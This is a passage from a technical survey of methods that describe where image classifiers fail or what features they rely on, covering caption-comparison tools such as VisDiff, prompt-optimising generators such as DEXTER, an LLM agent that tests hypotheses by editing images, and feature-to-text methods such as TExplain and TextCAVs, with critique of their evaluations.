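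Without ranking, top-1 accuracy on hard pairs fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Ranking with Vicuna, a language model that works from the captions, was much worse than not ranking. Vicuna has no access to what the captions left out, and it outputs only yes or no for each image, which is a coarser measure than CLIP's similarity. The exact statistic used for ranking matters less. Ranking by the difference between mean similarities, as the B2T score does, gave 0.60 on hard pairs and 0.69 on medium ones.

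Real image sets are less clean than the benchmark's. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between the two sets, top-1 accuracy on hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%. (The 63% comes from a separate set of runs, so it differs slightly from the figure in the table.) The benchmark also leaves out differences in object size, object position and image quality, all of which could affect a classifier.

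### Comparing mistakes with correct predictions

Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to find out where ResNets fail. They put the ImageNet pictures that both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 misclassified in set A, and the correctly classified ones in set B. VisDiff's top two phrases were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects".

The researchers checked the second phrase by using DETR, an object detector, to find the pictures with people. They kept only classes in which about half of the pictures show people. ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.2% on pictures with people and 70.0% on pictures without, and ResNet-101's was 68.8% and 72.3%.

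So the phrase described a real but small difference. If half of the pictures show people, these accuracies mean people appear in 52% of ResNet-50's mistakes and 49% of its correct predictions. A perfect detector of people would then have an AUROC of only about 0.52. "People interacting with objects" is narrower and may separate the sets better, but ResNet-50 also misclassifies 30% of the pictures without people.

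Dunlap and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with CLIP used as a classifier. Set A contained the pictures that CLIP got right and ResNet-50 got wrong, and set B contained the rest. For the class "tobacco shop", where CLIP was 96% accurate and ResNet-50 50%, the top phrase was "sign hanging from the side of a building". This seems to fit CLIP's known tendency to respond to writing in images.

However, the phrase depends very little on CLIP. CLIP missed only 4% of the pictures, so set A contains at least 92% of ResNet-50's mistakes, and set B consists almost entirely of its correct predictions. Replacing CLIP with any equally accurate classifier would give nearly the same two sets. The phrase may describe where ResNet-50 fails, but it isn't evidence that CLIP succeeds by reading the sign.

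The sets for a single class are also small. If the accuracies come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures per class, set A for "tobacco shop" has at most 25 pictures. Over three rounds, GPT-4 would read captions of nearly all of them, and CLIP would then rank the phrases GPT-4 proposed on the same pictures. As with phrase counts, the remedy is to check the phrases on pictures that weren't used to find them. When Dunlap and colleagues did this in comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion, "vibrant colors" had an AUROC of 0.72 on the images used to find it and 0.70 on images made from new prompts.

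### The phrase may not be the cause

Even if a phrase holds up on new pictures, it may describe something that only appears alongside what the classifier responds to. For example, people often appear with small objects, because a photograph that includes a whole person leaves less room for the object. In the invented figures below, the classifier does worse on small objects, and people have no effect of their own.

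| Object in the picture | With a person | Without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 pictures, 60% correct | 30 pictures, 60% correct |
| Large | 30 pictures, 80% correct | 70 pictures, 80% correct |
| All | 100 pictures, 66% correct | 100 pictures, 74% correct |

Accuracy is eight points lower on pictures with people, so VisDiff could report "people". It would be less likely to report the object's size, which captions seldom include. Comparing pictures with objects of similar size would reveal the mistake, but someone would only think to do this if they already suspected size. Changing the pictures, as described in the next section, is a more direct test.

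*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts VisDiff to chest X-rays, draws a causal conclusion without such a test. The researchers trained a classifier to predict patients' race from X-rays, which doctors can't do. To find out how it does so, they compared X-rays it labelled "White" with X-rays it labelled "Asian", using only those labelled with more than 95% confidence. The phrases for the "White" group mentioned implanted catheters ending at a particular point near the heart, and several phrases for the "Asian" group described normal lungs. The researchers concluded that such models mostly rely on non-biological cues, such as differences in medical practice.

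That may be true, but if the classifier's confident predictions are mostly correct, comparing X-rays of White and Asian patients without the classifier could give much the same list. Running RadDiff on X-rays chosen only by recorded race would show how much the classifier contributed.

### Asking questions instead of captioning

Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageSet2Text* that BLIP-2's captions limit VisDiff because they tend to be "overly generic". In one of its published failures, VisDiff compared cupcakes topped with buttercream to ones topped with fondant. If the captions don't describe the topping, GPT-4 can't find the difference.

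Longer captions don't solve this. Dunlap and colleagues had tried captions from LLaVA-1.5, which averaged 391 characters against 41 for BLIP-2, and top-1 accuracy on hard pairs fell from 0.61 to 0.51. ImageSet2Text instead asks specific questions and builds up a description of one set at a time:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a question about one aspect of the images, such as the colours in a desert landscape.
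2. The system answers the question for ten random images and summarises the answers as a hypothesis, such as "golden yellow".
3. WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies more general versions, such as "warm color".
4. CLIP checks each version on the whole set by comparing it with contradictory alternatives. The system keeps the most specific version that fits at least 80% of the images.
5. The result goes into a graph of facts about the set, which suggests the next question.

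To compare two sets, Riccio and colleagues gave both graphs to VisDiff's language model in place of the captions, and ranked its proposals with CLIP as before. Top-1 accuracy rose from VisDiff's 0.88 to 0.90 on easy pairs, from 0.75 to 0.77 on medium pairs, and from 0.61 to 0.66 on hard pairs. Top-5 accuracy was unchanged on easy pairs and rose by two or three percentage points on the others.

These gains are small, since five points on 50 hard pairs is two and a half correct answers. Some of the gain may also come from using a newer model than BLIP-2, and the researchers chose the final design partly by its results on 15 pairs from the same benchmark. Their phrases were better on five of six published VisDiff failures, but a comparison limited to VisDiff's failures favours any alternative.

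They also found that asking for 30 differences at once produced meaningless proposals, so they asked for 15 in each of two rounds. Each VisDiff round uses new images, but the graphs stay the same, so asking for a longer list adds no new evidence.

The 80% rule makes ImageSet2Text less suitable for finding a classifier's faults. The bird feeders in the first section appear in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so the rule would remove them from the description. The rule can also exaggerate differences, because a feature in 85% of one set and 75% of the other would appear in only one of the two graphs.

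### Models that read many images at once

Newer multimodal models accept many separate images, so they don't need a grid. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) tests whether captions still help, using the same model, Qwen3-VL, to write captions and to read images directly. Its benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, compares pictures of road users and traffic objects, some from the web and some cropped from driving footage. The footage comes in two collections, one sorted by human annotations and one by CLIP. The table shows top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

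| Method | Web images | Footage sorted by annotations | Footage sorted by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads 40 images per round, then ranking | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Model reads 40 captions per round, then ranking | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Model reads 200 images and ranks its own proposals | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

Truetsch and colleagues found that giving a model the images directly worked about as well as giving it captions. A separate ranking step with SigLIP 2 still helped, even though the model was given more images at once when that step was left out. They used only models with downloadable weights, so the ranking might help less with the strongest commercial models.

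When the researchers shuffled each pair of sets together until no real difference remained, the model without separate ranking still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It probably detected two groups among the images and treated them as the two sets. The same check is needed when a multimodal model compares a classifier's mistakes with its correct predictions, because an answer that stays the same after shuffling isn't evidence about the classifier.

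RadDiff's results on 57 pairs of X-ray sets separate the captioner's contribution from the ranker's. The scores are average grades on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Captioner | Ranker | Best grade among all proposals | Grade of the top proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General CLIP | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Trained on X-rays | General CLIP | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Trained on X-rays | CLIP trained on X-rays | 0.78 | 0.29 |

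The specialised captioner made the right difference much more likely to appear on the list, but only the specialised ranker often put it first. Showing the language model grids of images as well as captions raised the top grade from 0.30 to 0.33, which amounts to two more correct answers. Zooming in on relevant regions and running repeated rounds that built on the best earlier proposals raised it to 0.47.

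Multimodal models can also search much larger collections. *Visual Chronicles* (2025) describes a search for trends in millions of images and presents it as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Differences that affect few images

A serious fault may affect only a small part of a class. If a feature appears in 5% of set A, a sample of 20 images has a 64% chance of including it, usually in only one or two images. A language model is unlikely to mention a feature that appears in only one of 20 captions.

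In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets they made. Both sets mostly show the same thing, such as dogs, but they differ in an object, such as a surfboard, that appears in roughly 5% to 50% of the images. The researchers scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the object's name. VisDiff averaged 0.298 and tended to do worse when the object was rarer.

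One remedy is to choose the images to caption more carefully. Flora and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from their CLIP embeddings, then captioned only the ten images most typical of each set. This raised the average to 0.468. Another version uses no captions. It splits CLIP's embeddings into many features, finds the ones that differ most between the sets and labels them with common English words. It reached 0.548 when scored on the best of its top five features, and took about one hour, while VisDiff took more than five hours.

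Ranking by AUROC also puts rare features at a disadvantage. Suppose a sticker appears in 5% of a classifier's mistakes and in none of its correct predictions, while grass appears in 60% of the mistakes and 50% of the correct predictions. Even if both are detected perfectly, the sticker has an AUROC of 0.525 and the grass 0.55. The grass therefore ranks higher, although the classifier got every picture with the sticker wrong.

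A difference can therefore be real even when its AUROC is low. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, and used annotations and public statistics to confirm all eight top phrases. Three of the eight, including "people wearing work vests", had AUROCs between 0.541 and 0.547.

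## Captioning generated images and testing the result

VisDiff and the other comparison methods can only describe existing pictures. Two systems from October 2025 generate new ones, guided by the classifier's scores. DEXTER searches for words that make Stable Diffusion generate pictures the classifier assigns to a chosen class, then captions those pictures. SAIA, the self-reflective agent from the first section, starts with a guess about the classifier and generates pictures to test that guess.

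### Adjusting the prompt instead of the pixels

Activation maximisation, as in FEUD, normally adjusts pixels. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, adjusted the prompt of an image generator instead. Their method, DiffExplainer, is the forerunner of DEXTER. It looks for the prompt embedding $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[-\log P\big(c \mid G(z,t)\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the class, $z$ is the random noise from which the generator starts, and $G(z,t)$ is the finished picture. Each step uses new noise, so the prompt has to work for many pictures and not just one.

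The generated pictures often left out the object they were meant to show. For one older ImageNet classifier, the "bee" pictures showed flowers, the "flagpole" pictures showed the US flag, and the "dog sled" pictures showed dogs, snow and trees. An earlier method, which used a generator trained on a narrower set of images, did produce bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that such a generator can hide a classifier's faults because it can only produce what its training data contained.

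DiffExplainer also checks automatically whether the object is missing from the generated pictures. It makes ten pictures for each of the five internal features that matter most to a class, and an object detector and a segmentation model mark the pixels that belong to the class. If those pixels cover only a small share of the pictures on average, the method classifies the feature as spurious. Its results matched human labels more than 80% of the time for animal classes in which people had labelled all five features spurious, or none of them, but only about 50% of the time for classes with a mixture.

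An optimised embedding usually doesn't correspond to any words, so Pennisi and colleagues tried a version restricted to real words, which gave "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee". They found that the search sometimes got stuck, depending on the random seed.

### How DEXTER finds words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt made of real words. BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". DEXTER learns a single vector of 768 numbers, which it puts in front of the sentence to influence BERT's choices. BERT, Stable Diffusion and the classifier stay frozen.

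Choosing a word is a jump from one option to another, which normally blocks the gradient. DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of a random choice, so that the classifier's output can still guide the vector. Writing $v$ for the vector, $G(v)$ for the picture that results from the chosen words, and $q_i(y_i)$ for BERT's probability of putting the word $y_i$ in blank $i$, DEXTER minimises

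$$L(v) = -\log P\big(c \mid G(v)\big) - \sum_i \log q_i(y_i)$$

The first term rewards pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. The second makes BERT more likely to choose $y_i$, the best word found so far for that blank. Another word replaces $y_i$ only if its average result over all the times BERT has chosen it is better, so one high-scoring picture isn't enough.

In one run for the class "patio", the best word changed from "head" to "book", "man", "the", "republic", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". The search can therefore end at the class name, and we learn little from it about what the classifier uses. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

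Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. For half of the classes, people had labelled the classifier's five main features as spurious, and for the other half as core, meaning part of the object. The table shows the share of the 100 pictures generated for each class that the classifier assigned to that class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
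|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from the classes with spurious features, where naming the object often isn't enough. Removing the second term of the formula lowered DEXTER's average from 75.4% to 11.8%.

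### From words to a report

DEXTER's words alone can describe a class. For Waterbirds, four runs per class gave "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. For blond hair in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". B2T's keyword for the same class was "man", because B2T describes the classifier's mistakes. DEXTER finds the feature associated with the class, without using any photographs.

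Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training photographs and retrained the classifiers, as Kim and colleagues had done with B2T's keywords. Worst-group accuracy was 91.3% on CelebA and 90.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.4% and 90.7% for B2T. So the words were about as useful for retraining as keywords drawn from real mistakes.

To produce a full report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini captions each image, and a second instance writes the report from the captions. The instructions include "The report must end saying if the class is biased or not."

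To test the reports, the researchers trained two classifiers on FairFaces, a collection of portraits, to separate people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One training set had equal numbers of men and women. In the other set, men were over-represented among the younger people and women among the older ones. The last column gives the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, from a survey of 100 people.

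| Training set | Age group | Verdict | What the report mentions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 20–29 | "may exhibit some bias" | skin tone, idealised faces, slightly too many men | 4.20 |
| Skewed | 50–59 | biased | youthful looks, lighter skin, mostly women, serious expressions | 4.10 |
| Balanced | 20–29 | not biased | varied hair, skin tone and gender | 3.89 |
| Balanced | 50–59 | "not inherently biased" | mostly serious or neutral expressions | 3.88 |

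All four verdicts are right, and both reports on the skewed classifier mention the correct gender. But the survey is weak evidence of accuracy because the raters knew the answer. They read in the question how the researchers had trained the classifier, then rated whether the report correctly identified the presence or absence of gender bias. A rater could give a high score to a report that mentioned men briefly among several other things. A more informative test would be to hide the answer and ask people to guess from each report which dataset the classifier was trained on.

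The researchers also compared each report with one written from captions of the training photographs. A model that measures similarity of meaning gave scores from 0.85 to 0.92. These scores are hard to interpret without comparing reports on different classifiers, which might also score highly because all the reports follow the same template and discuss the same age groups.

### Does asking for a verdict cause false alarms?

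A language model that must report whether a class is biased may over-report bias, especially if the term is left undefined. Neither report on the balanced classifier ended with a false alarm, but two reports on one classifier are weak evidence. A system that wrongly reported bias half of the time would still get two independent cases right one time in four.

DEXTER also finds some ImageNet classes unbiased. In a comparison of four classifiers, it found "lion" unbiased in all four and "baseball player" biased in all four. It found "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in one trained to resist small changes to its input. The three results for that second network match human labels, since people had labelled all five main features as spurious for "baseball player" and as core for "lion" and "jeep". These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate.

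The details are less reliable than the verdicts. Three of the four FairFaces reports suggest biases that nobody planted. Some of these suggestions may come from the instructions, which tell the captioner to describe the ethnicity and age of any person. The captions will therefore mention skin tone whether or not it affects the classifier, which can lead to its discussion in the report.

The report on people in their fifties may also be wrong to attribute the youthful faces to social standards of attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned that women belong to the older group, so it would assign pictures of young women to that group too. The youthful faces would then be the report's best evidence of the planted gender bias rather than a separate problem.

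Small differences between captions can also arise by chance. If Stable Diffusion generated men and women equally often and gender had no effect on the classifier, 50 independent pictures would usually include between 18 and 32 men. Any report of a slight excess of men should therefore include the count. The instructions could also allow the answer "can't tell" and require the number of captions that support each claim.

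### When the caption describes the generator

DEXTER can only find features that Stable Diffusion can draw from a short phrase. The words in that phrase must be in the vocabularies of both BERT and CLIP, because BERT selects them and CLIP's text encoder processes them for Stable Diffusion. A particular watermark or an unusual texture may have no suitable word. A feature's absence from DEXTER's output is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

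The generator adds details that the prompt leaves out, so the captions for "sled" may mention snow even if the classifier responds only to the sled. The word "woman" could be misleading for blond hair in a similar way. If Stable Diffusion gives blond hair to women more often than to men, adding "woman" to the prompt will raise the score of a classifier that responds only to hair.

Still, when a classifier labels a picture of flowers "bee", we learn something about the classifier wherever the picture came from, though we can't be sure which part of the picture caused the label.

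Carnemolla and colleagues ran three controls. In the first, they generated three sets of 100 pictures from the same prompt for each of eight classes. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points across the three sets. This shows that random noise in the generator has little effect on that share. It doesn't rule out consistent biases, because a generator that always adds snow to sleds would also give stable results.

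The second control started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, averaging 76.8% against 75.4%, so a bad starting word does little harm. But both searches used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so any bias in those models would affect both.

The third control comes closest to testing the reports. A language model extracted visual phrases from each of 30 ImageNet reports, and the researchers added them to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points for the gain. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three.

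| Class | Phrases added from the report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| puck | ice hockey gameplay, player confrontations | 0% | 79% |
| miniskirt | women wearing miniskirts | 19% | 100% |
| snorkel | young individuals, sharks | 41% | 94% |
| balance beam | athletic attire, indoor training environments and others | 0% | 27% |
| rifle | individuals in dark clothing, sunglasses and others | 85% | 68% |

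The researchers count only "rifle" as a clear failure, but the added phrases may have helped the generator more than the classifier. "A picture of a puck" is ambiguous, and Stable Diffusion may not draw a hockey puck unless the prompt mentions ice hockey. The phrase for "miniskirt" just names the object again. To separate the two effects, one could prompt for "ice hockey gameplay" without a puck, check that no puck is visible, and see whether the classifier still outputs "puck". One could also add phrases from another class's report to find out how much a longer prompt helps regardless of what it adds.

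The FairFaces experiment controls better for Stable Diffusion's biases, because both classifiers went through the same pipeline. Those biases could explain why light skin appears in a report, but they can't easily explain why an excess of one gender appears in the reports on the skewed classifier but not in those on the balanced one. One pair of classifiers is limited evidence, but anyone can repeat the comparison with more pairs.

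Attributes can also come from a vision-language model instead of an optimised prompt. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses one to compile a hierarchy of attributes and combines it with a text-to-image diffusion model to explain classifiers. Its examples include faces, buildings and retinal scans. Wherever a phrase comes from, it still needs a test that changes the named feature and as little else as possible.

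### When a phrase becomes a claim about the classifier

A phrase such as "snow" becomes a claim about the classifier when someone predicts that changing the snow will change the classifier's output, and the prediction can then be right or wrong. To check it, one makes $n$ pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature $a$, and averages the difference in the score for class $k$:

$$\Delta_k(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_k\big(x_i^{\text{with } a}\big) - s_k\big(x_i^{\text{without } a}\big)\right]$$

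Take the two imagined husky classifiers again, one relying on fur and the other on snow. The scores below are invented.

| Picture | Classifier relying on fur | Classifier relying on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Husky in the snow, with a red collar | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The same, with grass instead of snow | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| The same, with short fur instead of thick fur | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| The same, with a blue collar instead of a red one | 0.92 | 0.90 |

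The second and third rows show the difference between the two classifiers. The last row shows that "red collar" describes the picture accurately but gives no information about how either classifier scores it.

This kind of test also deals with the problem from the previous section, where people in the images seemed to make a classifier less accurate but the real cause was small objects. Adding a person while keeping the object the same size won't change the score.

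An edit that doesn't change the response is harder to interpret. Suppose a detector responds to benches that are either wooden or on a beach. Replacing the wood with metal won't change its response to a wooden bench on a beach, because the beach alone is enough to trigger it. One has to vary a feature in several settings before concluding that it doesn't matter.

### How the agent tests its guesses

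*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* gives this work to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The agent writes short programs that can generate and edit pictures, get the classifier's scores, and find the highest-scoring real photographs. It uses these programs to test several guesses and then writes a conclusion.

Another instance of the language model then tests the conclusion by writing ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 pictures should show the object, but only the first ten should have the attribute. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent gets the pictures and scores back and starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds. The limit is ten rounds, which cost about $3.

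The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* follows the agent as it investigates a classifier that detects suits:

1. The agent looks at the highest-scoring photographs, with scores from 0.75 to 0.82, and guesses that the classifier prefers black suits. Test pictures score 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22, so colour doesn't explain the scores.
2. It tries corporate settings next. The scores are 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and it concludes that the classifier relies on these settings.
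3. The separate check contradicts this. Some pictures in corporate settings score low and some in other settings score high.
4. In the second round, the agent tests the angle of the suit and then compares male and female wearers. It now concludes that the classifier relies on a man wearing the suit.
5. In the new check, the example pictures predicted to score high get 0.65 to 0.75, and those predicted to score low get 0.17 to 0.27. The agent stops.

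The first conclusion may have looked right because image generators tend to draw men when asked for people in business clothes. The agent meant to vary the setting, but the wearer's gender may have changed with it.

### Models with planted dependencies

The researchers built 130 models with known dependencies to find out how often the agent is right. Each model combines an object detector, with score $O(x)$, and a second model that checks for an attribute. A bird detector that depends on beaches, for example, gives

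$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{bird elsewhere} \\ \text{random, from 0 to 0.1} & \text{no bird} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependency. If the detector's score is 0.89, the model gives a bird away from the beach a score of 0.445 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the score falls to 0.089, about as low as for a picture with no bird.

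The benchmark covers 18 types of dependency, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of people near the object. Some are deliberately unusual, such as a suit detector that scores suits higher when women wear them.

The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 newly generated pictures for which the agent's description correctly predicts a high or low score. It rose over the rounds for both strengths and ended above all three baselines. One baseline ran ten agents without self-reflection and kept the best description, so the gain didn't come only from more attempts.

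But the agent's own check works in almost the same way as the predictiveness score, so an agent that keeps revising until it passes the check should also score better. Comparing the descriptions with the planted truth is more informative. GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to that truth. For the stronger dependencies, it chose the self-reflective agent's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no difference.

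The gain from self-reflection was clearer on ten extra models with two planted attributes each. Five required both attributes, such as a bench detector that required wood and a beach. The self-reflective agent found both in four of these five, and the agent without self-reflection found both in none. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the self-reflective agent found both in only one, while the other agent found both in none. The researchers suggest that the agent tends to stop after finding one attribute. For the bench detector in this group, it reported traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden.

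The agent also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as the suit detector that responds more strongly to women. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, in which the language model's expectations limit which guesses it tries. This matters because people are also most likely to miss unexpected dependencies.

These models are simpler than real classifiers because each follows one or two explicit rules, while a trained network combines many features that each have some effect. We therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score how often the agent would be right about an ordinary ResNet-50.

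### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

The researchers also used the agent on two real models. One was CLIP's image encoder, which they turned into a detector by measuring how closely images matched texts such as "a picture of a scientist". The other was YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving. The agent reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that it detects cyclists better from behind or at 45 degrees.

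They then checked the findings on real photographs with and without each attribute. Each cell gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

| Model | Concept | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP | scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP | wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
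| YOLOv8 | pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the predicted sign, but their sizes vary a lot. The effect for wine glasses nearly disappears in real photographs, while the effect for cyclists is much larger there. A small difference in CLIP similarity can still matter, because CLIP's scaling factor magnifies it.

The real photographs have no generator artefacts, but using them again means comparing different pictures. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller, further away or partly hidden, which could also explain the drop from 0.49 to 0.07. The generated pictures and the real photographs have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more convincing than either result alone.

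A dependency isn't always a fault. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult in a picture is a teacher, but it would be dangerous for a car's pedestrian detector to depend on crosswalks. The researchers leave it to the people who use the model to judge whether a dependency is acceptable.

### Edits that change more than intended

The test depends on how well each pair of pictures isolates the attribute. A generator that replaces snow with grass may also make the picture darker, change the dog's pose or draw a different breed. If the husky score then falls, any of these changes could be responsible. The agent's final check uses pictures generated from separate prompts, which usually differ even more than a picture and its edited copy. Averaging over ten of them reduces the effect of random differences, but not of differences that always accompany the attribute.

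Under the editing tool's instructions, the agent should avoid requests such as "remove" and use "replace" instead. If it replaces a tie with a scarf, the test measures the combined effect of removing the tie and adding the scarf.

In one experiment, the researchers tested how well the agent copes with a faulty generator by replacing half of the prompts with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. The agent noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials. It often switched to editing real photographs or ignored the bad pictures.

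In another experiment, the agent studied a tie detector that depended on the wearer being a man. The researchers changed "a person" in its prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the dependency every time, but needed more rounds when the generated people were mostly men. If nearly every generated person with a tie is a man, the scores stay high and the pictures don't show that gender matters. Even with unaltered prompts, the generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

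Extra edits can help detect subtle failures, such as a background edit that slightly changes the lighting, which are harder to notice than unrelated pictures. Suppose the husky score is 0.90 in snow and 0.31 on grass. If it is 0.87 on white sand, the classifier probably responds to a bright background and not to snow in particular. If replacing the snow with different snow also lowers the score to about 0.3, the editing process itself is lowering the score. A person should also look at a sample of the image pairs, since they can often see that the dog has changed along with the background.

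## Descriptions drawn from the classifier's own features

Editing a picture can show that a classifier depends on snow, but only if someone thinks to test for snow. Using another model to translate the classifier's features into words can also suggest what to test. Several papers call this text more faithful than ordinary captions because it is generated from the classifier's own features. Whether it is more faithful depends on what the translating model was trained on and whether the method accounts for how the classifier uses its features.

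### Captions written from features

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) connects a classifier to the language model BERT through a translator, a three-layer network that turns the classifier's features into input for BERT. Only the translator is trained, while the classifier and BERT stay frozen.

The translator learned from 14 million pictures with captions, drawn from the COCO and Visual Genome collections and from the web. For each picture, the classifier computes the features $Z$, the translator $r$ converts them, and the language model gives a probability for each word $w_i$ of the caption. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise

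$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p\big(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},\, r(Z)\big)$$

TExplain trains a captioner in the same way as BLIP, but with the classifier's image encoder. To describe a picture, it samples 1,000 sentences and keeps the most frequent words. This removes made-up details that appear only once, but not words that the language model often adds.

The researchers applied TExplain to a vision transformer (ViT) and ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories. For the "fish" category, the word "water" was more prominent than "fish", and the words for "bird" included "tree" and "branch". When the researchers covered the objects with pieces of background, the classifier still labelled one picture as a kind of bird and another as a vehicle. These covered pictures, rather than the words, provide good evidence that the classifier uses backgrounds.

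Three "faithfulness tests" have a similar weakness:

- For pictures that kept their label with the object covered, the researchers checked whether the words named the background. For a steam locomotive, they included "smoke" and "track".
- People counted how many of the ten most frequent words matched the picture, and judged whether the top word was relevant to the predicted class.
- The researchers applied TExplain to Stable Diffusion's internal representation of a picture and compared the text with BLIP's captions of the finished picture. The average similarity over 26 categories was 0.845.

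An ordinary captioner would probably pass all three tests, because they mostly check whether the words fit the picture. In the Waterbirds dataset, "water" outweighed "bird" for waterbirds in the training set, while the two were more balanced in the test set. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the photographs.

TExplain also never uses the classifier's final layer. Two classifiers with the same encoder would get the same words even if one final layer relied on fur and the other on snow. The translator also has access to information that the final layer lacks. This ViT outputs 768 numbers for each of 576 patches and for one extra token, or 443,136 in total, slightly more than the picture's 442,368 colour values. In a standard ViT, the final layer uses only the extra token's 768 numbers.

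The words were still useful for retraining. Taghanaki and colleagues selected the Waterbirds training pictures whose top word wasn't "bird", a little over a quarter of them. They masked the area that matched the top word in each picture and trained the classifier further on the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. An earlier method that masks every picture reached 95.2%, a difference well within the variation between three runs. Nobody tried selecting the pictures with an ordinary captioner, which could also have produced the word "water".

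### Turning a word into a direction

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, work in the opposite direction, from a word to the features. They learn two linear maps: $h$ converts CLIP embeddings into the classifier's features, and $g$ converts them back. With $z(x)$ for the classifier's features of picture $x$, training minimises

$$\lVert h(f_V(x)) - z(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert g(z(x)) - f_V(x)\rVert^2$$

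plus a penalty if a vector changes on a round trip through both maps. Texts enter the training only through this penalty, because the classifier can't compute features for a text.

A word $t$ then becomes a direction in the classifier's feature space, $v_t = h(f_T(t))$. The directional derivative measures how fast the score for class $k$ changes as the features move that way:

$$S_{t,k} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k(z + \epsilon v_t) - s_k(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla s_k(z) \cdot v_t$$

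If $z$ is the input to the final layer, the score is a weighted sum and its gradient is the list of weights. The formula becomes $S_{t,k} = \sum_j w_{kj} v_{tj}$, which doesn't depend on any image. Once the maps exist, testing a new word takes almost no time.

Suppose the two imagined husky classifiers have the same three features but different weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Direction | Fur classifier, weights (2, 0, 0) | Snow classifier, weights (0, 2, 0) |
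|---|---|---|---|
| thick fur | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| snow | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| red collar | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 |

For "snow" and the fur classifier, the sum is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.4. The top word is right for both classifiers. But "snow" gets a positive value even for the fur classifier, which ignores snow, because the word's direction includes a little of the fur feature. This can happen if snow and thick fur often appear together in the pictures used to train the maps.

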